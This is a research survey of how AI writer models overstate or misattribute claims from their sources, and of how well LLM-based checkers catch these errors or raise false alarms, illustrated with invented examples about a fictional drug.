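A claim can overstate its source while sharing its subject and nearly all its words. In the earlier example of Zelorin, the fictional sleeping pill, dropping "may" turned a cautious claim into a definite one, but a checker that looks for matching words would still find almost all of the claim's words in the source.

An *overstatement* is a claim that is stronger, broader or more certain than its source. A *misattribution* attaches a genuine detail to the wrong thing, for instance by giving one trial's result as another's. Both are harder to catch than an invented fact, because a checker who searches the source will find a passage that looks like support, whereas a search for an invented fact usually finds nothing.

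*Qualifiers* are words and phrases that limit a claim, though they are easy to mistake for matters of style. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) argues that wording such as "may" or "is associated with" can define the claim. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in research articles and found them in nearly all articles in most fields, so a writer model could drop a hedge from almost any paper. People drop hedges too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations, and in one case "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

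### Types of overstatement

These examples are all invented.

| Type | Source | Faulty claim |
|---|---|---|
| Added detail | Harrow tested Zelorin on 60 adults. | Harrow tested Zelorin on 60 adults in three hospitals. |
| Lost hedge | Zelorin may improve sleep. | Zelorin improves sleep. |
| Wider population | Zelorin reduced anxiety in women over 60. | Zelorin reduced anxiety in women. |
| Longer period | Patients slept better during the four-week trial. | Zelorin gives patients lasting better sleep. |
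| "Should" turned into "must" | Patients should avoid alcohol. | Patients must avoid alcohol. |
| Association turned into cause | People who took Zelorin had fewer falls. | Zelorin prevents falls. |
| One study turned into a consensus | One trial found that Zelorin reduced anxiety. | Researchers agree that Zelorin reduces anxiety. |
| Range turned into a single figure | Zelorin added 10 to 40 minutes of sleep. | Zelorin adds 40 minutes of sleep. |
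| Omitted condition | Patients may stop Zelorin suddenly only if they have taken it for less than a week. | Patients may stop Zelorin suddenly. |

The last error is probably the most dangerous, because the claim permits something the source rules out for anyone who has taken the drug for more than a week.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, give real examples of several of these types. One answer stated that Ebola's R₀, the average number of people each patient infects, is 2.0, and cited a passage that put it at around 1.5 to 2.0. Another cited a trial in children with a particular kind of prolonged seizure for a claim about patients in general. They compare a claim with its source in five respects: the relation between two things, certainty, scope, time and numerical precision. The source supports the claim's wording only if

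strength of claim ≤ strength of source, in each respect

A claim can be too strong in one respect and weaker than its source in another, so a checker has to compare each respect separately. For example, "Zelorin cures anxiety in some adults" covers fewer people than a source about all adults, but it claims a much larger effect.

Added detail is a slightly different error from overstatement, and Wang and colleagues leave it out of their test. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims and quotations, likewise labels a claim as overstated only if the quotation contains a weaker version of the same point.

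Overstatement can also be scored by degree. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used eight models to score 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers, from 0 for a well-supported claim to 1 for a clear overstatement. The models compared each claim with evidence from the rest of the same paper, first using only that evidence and then adding each peer reviewer's comments. Two human experts also rated a sample of 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was moderate to good (0.62, where 1 is perfect). If an abstract overstates its paper's results and a writer model repeats the overstatement, a checker that reads only the abstract will probably pass it.

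Adding hedges everywhere does not fix overstatement. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that a new qualification can correct an overclaim but can also introduce a doubt the source does not raise.

### How often writer models overstate

The best-known figures come from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 journal abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They then recorded whether each original and each summary contained a "generalised" conclusion, which could take any of three forms:

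- A *generic* describes a whole category without a number or a word like "some". One trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. A Llama model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.
- A result in the *present tense* seems to hold beyond the people studied. In one summary, the finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats became the statement that it "does not significantly increase" them.
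- A *recommendation* tells readers what to do. One abstract mentioned implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that they should consider more formal designs.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

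| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

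The study's most quoted results are also odds ratios, which sound larger than the differences in percentages. In Llama 3.3's summaries, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 39 times those in the original abstracts. In the medical sample, that corresponds to a rise from 20% to 89%. For full articles, the odds were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models might have compared better with press releases, since press officers have more reason to exaggerate.

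Newer models did worse overall, but not in every case. ChatGPT-4.5's rate was 41% with the plain request, well below that of the older ChatGPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 40%. All of these models are now at least a generation old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

The rates also don't measure how often claims are unsupported, because Peters and Chin-Yee classified conclusions by their grammar and did not judge whether each generalisation was justified. One of their examples of overgeneralisation is a DeepSeek summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about weight-loss surgery and cancer, a change many editors would accept. The dulaglutide summary is a much clearer error, because it dropped the doses and the 26-week limit and added a general claim of safety. The rates include both kinds of change, so they don't show how common the serious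 ones are.

Why the models generalise is still uncertain. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that they pick up the habit from scientific writing, and Peters adds that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound widely useful. A follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), *Generics in science communication*, compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It suggests that models may overuse generics because they rate their credibility too highly, but also that a model's reading may sometimes be appropriate. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, often justified its ratings by referring to related findings or a scientific consensus. That could be a good reason to believe a broad claim, but it does not show that the paper being summarised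 supports it.

Training on scientific text may not make models more careful. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared models trained further on scientific papers with the general models they were built from. They define overclaiming as exaggerating a claim's scope, exclusivity or certainty, though they measured only certainty. Overall, the science-trained models worded their answers very slightly more assertively but assigned lower probabilities to the words they wrote. The smaller SciTulu model, for example, scored 4.82 on a six-point scale of certainty in wording, against 4.77 for its base model. Unlike the science-trained models overall, the larger SciTulu model assigned higher probabilities than its base model. The models wrote from memory, so the study does not show how they would treat a source they were given.

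*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of errors in cited answers. Its dataset, CiteTrace, has 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web. In 30.6% of these, the citing sentence did not faithfully reflect the cited page, and the rate for individual models ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%. Most citing sentences were either fully supported by the page or had no basis in it, and intermediate distortions, such as a lost qualifier, were rare.

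That result seems to suggest that overstatement is a small part of the problem, but a model, GPT-4o-mini, made all the judgements. It agreed well with human raters on a sample of 200 citations, but it could have done so while missing most subtle distortions if these were rare in the sample. Parts of a page that the researchers' program failed to extract might also support some of the apparently baseless claims.

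### How often checkers miss overstatements

Writer models' error rates do not show how many of those errors a checker would catch. To measure that, Wang and colleagues built ForceBench, which pairs a supported claim with an overstated version of it. Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs, and the final test uses 198. A checker judges each claim separately against the same passage and should give the supported version the higher score:

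failure rate = pairs in which the overstated claim scores as high or higher / all pairs

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash each judged all the pairs, giving 792 comparisons. When asked only whether the passage supported the claim, the models failed 374 comparisons (47.2%). When asked whether the passage justified the strength of the claim, they failed 194 (24.5%). Listing the five kinds of overstatement in the prompt made no further difference to the failure rate. With a list of irrelevant criteria in the prompt, the models failed 50.9% of comparisons, so longer instructions do not explain the improvement.

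These failure rates include more than false acceptances. A tie also counts as a failure, and a model can tie by passing both claims or by rejecting both. Under the better prompt, with a pass scored as 1 and a rejection as 0, supported claims scored 0.754 higher on average. Since the models got 598 comparisons right, that average implies that a model preferred the overstated claim in only about one comparison. Nearly all the other failures must have been ties or unusable replies. The published totals do not separate ties in which both claims passed from ties in which both were rejected.

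Wang and colleagues also tested simple programs. One that counted shared words failed on 32.8% of pairs, and one that also looked for dropped qualifiers, such as a missing "may", failed on 23.2%. The second program did slightly better than the models, but the comparison favored it. Word counts give finely graded scores that seldom tie, whereas the models could choose only among two or three levels. The second program was also designed around the same kinds of change as the test, yet it still failed on 35.0% of changes to numbers and 43.6% of changes to dates or periods.

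With the plain prompt, the models were best at catching claims that changed the relation, such as from association to cause. These changes often replace a conspicuous word. The models were worse at catching changed numbers, changed time periods and dropped hedges. Because the researchers chose passages with clear limits to test, the failure rate in ordinary text could be quite different.

A writer model can also mislead by leaving out a whole sentence. Suppose a report describes Zelorin's benefits in one sentence and its side effects in the next. A summary that repeats only the first contains no unsupported claim, so a checker that tests each claim separately has nothing to reject.

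Fox and colleagues tested how well model judges detect errors in notes of medical consultations. They took accurate notes and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The judge read the transcript with each version of the note, and the researchers recorded how often it scored the flawed one lower. Random scoring would rank the flawed note lower about half the time. Across eight judge designs, the judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing.

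Rewording the prompt or combining several votes did not solve the problem. The paper's explanation is that an open question about what is missing gives the model no text to examine. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but even then, the two best methods detected only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions. They wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of the complete notes.

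*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same imbalance when three older Qwen models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that the researchers had added, but the two smaller ones restored only 10% and 15% of the missing correct entries. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five needless additions for each list that was already complete.

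A lost hedge falls between these cases, because the claim appears in the text being checked but the missing word does not. Neither study tested lost hedges separately, so the studies offer a plausible explanation for the ForceBench results but no direct evidence for it.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show why a program can't check a number just by searching for an exact match, even though numbers seem easier to check than hedges. They examined papers by AI agents that had run their own experiments, using a public benchmark that includes the agents' files. For 256 numbers from 18 papers, human annotators searched the files for a result that matched both the value and what the paper said it measured.

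Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 158 of the numbers to the right result. Another 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than reported results. The remaining 53 were unsupported. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but as a different quantity or from a different experiment or run, and six had no source in the files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source.

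| Error | Number in the paper | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An average error of 0.045 | The standard deviation of another run |
| Wrong method | A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The method it was compared with |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 with raw input | A run with processed input |
| Unrelated line | A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
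| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

Even the six numbers without a source were not necessarily invented, since an agent could have calculated a value while writing and never saved it. The count of 47 may be slightly low, because when the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the first labels, five changed, all to "wrong source".

Searching the agents' files for a value misses most of these errors because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. The search found a match for 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for values they had deliberately made wrong, 87% of those also had a match.

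Their own checker therefore compares the context as well as the value. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model:

1. It takes a number from the paper along with the words around it or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to the same number. It ignores large blocks of raw data and anything the agent wrote for human readers, such as drafts of the paper.
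3. It scores each match by the words that the two contexts share.
4. It repeats the search with ten *decoys*, which are nearby wrong values in the same context. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

The score for a match is

score = shared words / (√all different words × √words in the paper's context)

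Suppose the paper's context has nine different words and the file's context has four. If they share three, there are ten different words in all, and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. If they share only one, there are twelve, and the score is 1 / (√12 × √9), or about 0.10, which is too low.

One paper gives the value 0.8749 after the words "the high-density half-chain entropy rises". The checker found 0.87487 in a file under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38, and no decoy scored as high. It certified the number, and the annotators agreed. The value 0.1000 from the last row of the table had 24 matches, but the best was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

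The two tests protect against different mistakes. The context score provides most of the protection against misattribution. However, a wrong value can appear next to the right words by chance, so without the decoy test the checker would certify 18.9% of deliberately wrong values. The decoy test reduces this to 1.3%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the passage from the paper and the three best matches from the files. The table compares the methods on the 211 numbers that were reported results.

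| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 50 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 |
| Context and decoys | 49% | 7 of 53 |

All 19 of Claude's false acceptances were numbers from the wrong source. The comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because only the annotators could open other files. But Claude had an advantage over an ordinary checker, because the program had already found the most likely matches.

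The rule-based checker wrongly accepts fewer numbers but leaves many more unresolved. The sample included extra approved numbers, and in ordinary proportions the checker would certify only about a third of traceable numbers. Of the 126 numbers it declined to certify, 80 were traceable, often because a sentence with several results had lowered the score. A refusal is therefore a reason to check the number by hand, not evidence that it is wrong. Of the 129 numbers that the researchers had kept out of tuning, Claude and the checker both accepted 52, and 51 of these were traceable.

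These results come from one benchmark and a small number of papers, so the share of misattributed numbers may differ elsewhere. The method also depends on descriptive labels, so it would be of little use for files that have result labels like "output1" and "output2".

### Outdated documents

A claim can also match its source exactly and still be unsupported, because a newer document had replaced the source by the date the claim is about. If a company changed its refund policy in June, the old policy does not support a claim about the rules in July, even if the writer model quotes it accurately.

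Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether checkers notice when an answer cites a standard that has been replaced. They used 48 pairs of internet standards, each made up of an older document and the newer one that replaced it. For each pair, they asked which document specified a certain technology on a certain date and supplied an answer that cited the older one. The checker saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. They counted the error as caught only if the checker gave the replacement as its reason.

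The four models caught between 31 and 46 of the 48 outdated citations when given only these texts. Shah and colleagues then added a line from a record of which standards were still in force. When the record was correct, the models caught 47 or 48, and a program that looked up the record would have caught all 48.

In the more revealing test, Shah and colleagues removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

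| Model | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every model did worse with the faulty record than with no record, although it still had both texts. The models let most of the missed citations pass without comment. The statement "no replacement recorded" was literally true, yet it lowered performance almost as much as "in force". Removing a second random set of replacements gave much the same result.

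The models may have left some conflicts between the record and the texts unreported because the reply format had no option for reporting them. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, but the other models each used it at most three times.

A warning that the record was incomplete led three of the models to catch nearly all the errors they had stopped catching, but it also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 correct answers that cited an older standard which a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected eight of these when given only the texts, none when the record was added, and eight again when the warning was added. The warning seems to have made the models disregard the record rather than weigh it against the texts.

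The replacements that the models caught from the texts alone also need some caution. Every updated standard that the models wrongly rejected had nearly the same title as its newer companion, which suggests that the models treated similar documents as replacements. When the two titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 of 15 real replacements and Claude caught 7. These standards are also public, so the models may have remembered some of the replacements from training. However, the models accepted nearly all the answers that cited the same standards for a date before the replacement, so they were not simply rejecting old documents.

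Shah and colleagues tested only cases where a whole document was replaced. Contracts and regulations often change one clause at a time, and a checker would then have to work out which parts of the old text still apply. That is probably harder, particularly if the amendment is missing from the record and the search never retrieves it.

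## Supported claims that are rejected

A checker that looks hard for overstatement will also reject some claims that the source supports. It may treat a fair paraphrase as a change of meaning, or a rounded number as a wrong one. It may also report a real difference in wording as a serious mistake, even if the difference would mislead nobody. An editor who trusts such a report wastes time, and a program that acts on it may replace a correct sentence with a worse one.

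### Where strict and lenient readers disagree

Korman and colleagues propose that a source supports a claim only if a typical reader would be justified in inferring the claim from it. Under this standard, a reader who rejects a claim should be able to describe a realistic situation in which the source is true and the claim is false. A reader who accepts the claim should be able to show that the source rules this situation out, or that the difference doesn't matter for the claim.

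Suppose a report on the invented sleeping pill Zelorin gives an average gain of 28.7 minutes of sleep, and the claim is that patients in the trial gained about half an hour. A strict reader who rejects the claim has to show that the 1.3-minute difference matters, for instance because the text making the claim goes on to say that the drug met a 30-minute target. Otherwise, the claim is supported. Models have been too strict about rounding. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often called a claim false if it contained any rounded number, until the researchers changed the prompt. Most of the claims that a Qwen3 model called false also differed from the source only by minor rounding, which the researchers had allowed so that the claims would sound natural.

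The next example comes from Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*. According to a video about a rare disorder, nail changes usually affect the thumbs and decrease "in frequency with each finger". According to an AI answer that cites the video, the changes decrease in *severity*. The strict reader can easily describe a counterexample in which the disorder rarely affects the little fingernail but destroys it when it does. To accept the claim, the lenient reader would need another passage in the video about milder changes on the other fingers. Without one, the strict reader is right, though the mistake would do most viewers little harm. Three models judged this claim, and their verdicts were "overstated", "unverifiable" and "supported".

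The hardest of the three cases is in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* The claim names two men and states that they threw bacon at a mosque and got eight months in jail. The evidence describes a pair who threw bacon at a man and were each sentenced to eight months at a London court, but it doesn't name them. A lenient reader can argue that such an unusual crime must be the same one. But the evidence would read the same if the claim named the wrong people, so supporting the whole claim would also take something like a court report that names the two men. The dataset's annotators and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted the claim, while a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model answered "not enough information". The stricter verdict seems better for a newspaper, where a wrong name would mean accusing an innocent person.

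### Answering "not enough information" too often

In many false alarms, the checker labels a supported claim as lacking evidence rather than as wrong. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three small open models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. For each claim, the models read the five source sentences that a search had ranked highest. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims (33.7%), and Llama 3.1 did so for 206 (24.0%). Mistral made the opposite error, often accepting claims that lacked support. The middle two columns below are calculated from the published results.

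| Model | Supported claims not passed | Unsupported claims passed | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 3% | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 8% | 72.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 20% | 63.9 |

Choosing a checker by macro F1 alone would favour Qwen3, which scored highest but also rejected the most supported claims. Its lead came mainly from the contradicted claims, of which it recognised 80%, compared with 39% for Llama and 27% for Mistral.

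Some of Qwen3's abstentions may have been correct given the text it received. In a preliminary test on scientific claims, the search's top five results included at least one relevant sentence for 94% of claims, but checking a claim can require more than one. The researchers did not report this figure for the clinical claims, which make up more than three-quarters of the test. They also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode and told it to answer "support" only if the evidence *clearly* supported the claim.

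They then tried a more cautious design, in which a claim passed only if both the language model and an older entailment model judged it supported. With Qwen3, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. The share of supported claims that passed fell from 63% to 49%. The entailment model was only 37% accurate, so this result is weak evidence about combining two good checkers.

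Missing evidence is a less likely explanation in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, because the models always received the annotators' own answers, mixed with unrelated passages. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered "not enough information" for 59 of 105 supported claims. It accepted 44 as supported, while the 9-billion-parameter model accepted 72. When the larger model gave a verdict other than "not enough information", it was right slightly more often than the smaller one (81% against 75%).

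The same reluctance helped when the researchers removed the annotators' answers and left only the unrelated passages. The smaller model still gave a verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and the larger one on 21. The larger model may therefore have been more cautious in general, rather than much better at telling when the evidence was enough. It was also at a disadvantage in this test, because the researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller model and ran all the models without written reasoning. *CAAFC* (2026) likewise suggests that a large GPT model did worse than a smaller Gemma model because it "over-analyzes" claims, but this is based on only a few of the model's justifications.

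Rules in the surrounding program can add more abstentions, as they did in the experiments by Pavlíček and colleagues.

### Why a high flag rate does not prove a checker too strict

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello collected 11,943 claims from answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, each citing one YouTube video. Three other models judged every claim against the cited video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The ranges below cover medical, economic and general questions.

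| Judge | Claims flagged as unsupported | Share of its flags labelled "overstated" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% to 18.7% | 60% to 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% to 6.0% | 6% to 9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7% to 6.5% | 11% to 18% |

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-5.2 exaggerates small differences. But a flag rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = w × c + (1 − w) × f

Here w is the share of claims that are unsupported, c is the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches, and f is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how a judge's errors, measured by c and f, distort its score and how to correct for them. Without knowing c and f, we can't tell from the flag rate which judge is better.

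Flag rates alone can't show which of two judges is more accurate. Suppose one judge flags 15% of a set of claims and another flags 5%. If 15% of the claims are unsupported, the first judge could be perfect, and the second must miss at least two-thirds of the unsupported claims. If only 5% are unsupported, the second could be perfect, and the first must wrongly flag at least 10.5% of the supported claims.

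Human labels could decide between Gemini and GPT-5.2, but this audit doesn't have enough of them on the disputed claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. On a different sample, it missed only one of the 46 claims that a second annotator had labelled unsupported, and it raised few false alarms. The researchers chose both samples so that Gemini had passed half the claims in each. The dispute is over claims that Gemini passed and GPT-5.2 flagged, and each sample of about 100 probably contained only a few of these.

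The prompt may also explain part of the gap. It instructed the judges to accept a claim that accurately summarises the topic, action or prediction in a video, but to mark a claim as overstated if it turned "might" into "is". A claim can do both, and GPT-5.2 may have given more weight to the second instruction.

Other flagged claims had no support in the transcript but were supported by the video. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the video for 997 claims from a sample in which half had counted as unsupported. The model judged 62.6% of them supported, which suggests that about 125 claims gained support from something on screen.

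A flag that looks like a false alarm can also be correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges noticed a particular false claim planted to mislead the writer model. Judges also flagged answers that had avoided this claim, and the scoring counted those flags as mistakes. When people reviewed 25 of these flags, they found no genuine false alarms. The judge had found a different error in 22 cases, two cases were labelling mistakes, and one was unclear.

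### When most flags are wrong

Even a fairly good checker raises mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the wrong claims but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 40 wrong claims and 95 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

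Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are right. An editor who spent five minutes on each flag would work for more than eleven hours, almost eight of them on sound claims. The check is still useful, because only 1.2% of the claims that passed are wrong, compared with 5% of the claims in the original text.

More of the same checker's flags would be correct if the text had more errors. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, it would raise 240 flags, and 160 of them would be correct. We therefore can't expect the share of correct flags on a test set full of planted errors to hold for ordinary writing.

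When errors are rare, reducing false alarms also helps more than catching the last few errors. In the original example, even if a checker caught all 50 wrong claims, only 34% of its flags would be right. If it caught 40 but wrongly flagged only 2% of the sound claims, 68% of its flags would be right.

### Trading one error for the other

A checker that gives each claim a probability of being wrong can be made stricter or more lenient by moving the cut-off. The best cut-off depends on what each mistake costs. If a claim has probability p of being wrong, passing it has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a missed error. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. It pays to flag the claim when

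p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm takes five minutes of an editor's time and a missed error leads to two hours of corrections, the cut-off is 5/125, or 4%. If a program rewrites every flagged sentence without human review, a false alarm may damage correct text. If that damage is as bad as a missed error, the cut-off rises to 50%. The formula needs accurate probabilities, which checkers such as Jev don't always provide.

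How often a prompted checker rejects supported claims depends largely on the prompt's wording. The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* tells the judge to choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit only when it truly can't decide between two. To prevent one kind of false alarm, the prompt also tells the judge not to fault an answer for relying on the user's own description of the patient in the question.

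The examples in a prompt can unintentionally change how often a model accepts claims. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model that judged answers to questions about videos. When three-quarters of the example verdicts were acceptances, the model accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. When three-quarters were rejections, its acceptance rate was close to the human rate. Examples of rejected claims may therefore be safer than expected, though the experiment did not test a more extreme skew.

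In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested models on real legal citations, some of them altered to point to the wrong page of the right case, before and after making the prompt stricter. The stricter prompt told models to check that any quoted words appeared on the page and that the page supported the specific statement, not just the topic. On court opinions, it led all 14 model configurations to catch more of the wrong pages but also to reject more of the original citations.

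| Model, court opinions | Wrong pages caught, before and after | Original citations rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4%, 66.2% | 11.2%, 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2%, 77.9% | 11.9%, 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5%, 51.5% | 4.1%, 5.1% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical without making them more selective. That is a little harsh, because for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of wrong pages caught rose by more percentage points than the share of original citations rejected. When errors are rare, however, the added false alarms can outnumber the added catches. If 50 of 1,000 citations pointed to the wrong page, the new prompt would lead GPT-4.1 to catch about 14 more of them and raise about 109 more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about seven or eight more and raise about ten more false alarms. Some of these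 false alarms might be real citation errors, since Verma assumed that the original citations were correct.

Extended reasoning reduced both missed wrong pages and false alarms. On the original prompt, GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% of the wrong pages without it and 59.8% with it, while its false-alarm rate fell from 15.6% to 13.1%. A stricter prompt, by contrast, may reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

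A lawyer would probably accept many false alarms, because dismissing one takes a few minutes of reading a page of a judgment, while a citation that does not support the argument can embarrass the lawyer in court. For an editor with thousands of low-stakes claims, the same checker could take more time than it saves. People who see mostly wrong flags may also stop reading them carefully.

### False alarms in model-written reviews and corrections

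Reviews of scientific papers give some idea of how often current models report errors that aren't there. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested 12 systems on recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers, including copies with no planted errors. Excluding two small specialised models, at most 9% of each system's flags on the clean astrophysics papers were clearly false. On the machine-learning papers, the rate was below 10% for six of nine systems and 22.7% for the worst.

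These figures are shares of *flags*, so they are not comparable with the 10% of sound claims in the worked example. They can also rise when the number of false complaints falls. With a longer, more detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 made 9 false complaints about the machine-learning papers instead of 12, but its rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69. The researchers also left out vague or uncertain complaints before scoring, and other models made most of the final judgements.

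Flags about mathematics were by far the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues such as inconsistencies between sections. A checker's overall false-alarm rate can therefore be very different from its rate for a particular type of issue.

Few of these complaints were false, but a true complaint can still be trivial. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a large AI conference where each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside the human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, authors and committee members rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, but also rated them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may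 have answered more often.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, found less sign of exaggeration. They built a checker from GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas or a table that contradicts the text. They reviewed its 316 flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The checker rated 76 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially serious and the reviewers rated 86 that way, with 62 in common, so the checker overrated 14 and underrated 24. But the reviewers were judging their own checker, and they often found it hard to agree on what counted as serious.

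Many of the 53 false flags had simple causes. In one case, the program that converted the PDF to text had dropped a square-root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. In another, the checker misread the indentation of an algorithm. It also objected to a paper's use of Z for a quantity that other papers usually call something else, although the paper had defined Z precisely. A reader can usually dismiss such flags quickly by checking the original page.

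Asking a model for corrections may cause false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models descriptions of programming tasks with correct and faulty solutions. The models rejected correct code more often when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any fault than when it asked only for a yes or no. This result is for code, but asking an editor model to "find and fix the errors" in prose similarly implies that there are errors.

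A checker can also find a real mistake but propose a bad correction. Bianchi and colleagues' checker proposed fixes for 207 of the mistakes that the researchers had confirmed, and 157 of the fixes (75.8%) were correct. The other 50 were wrong or did not solve the problem.

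## Benchmarks that test the checkers, and the quality of their labels

Most of the error rates given so far come from tests with the same basic design. Each item has a document, a claim and a label, which records whether human readers thought the document supported the claim. The checker receives only the document and the claim, and its score depends on how often its verdict matches the label. If the label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error.

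Some researchers plant the errors themselves, which makes labelling easier. To build the SummEdits benchmark, described in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) checked a few summaries by hand and then generated many edited versions of each. Annotators' estimated agreement on these versions was about 0.9, and each item cost about a twentieth as much as in earlier benchmarks.

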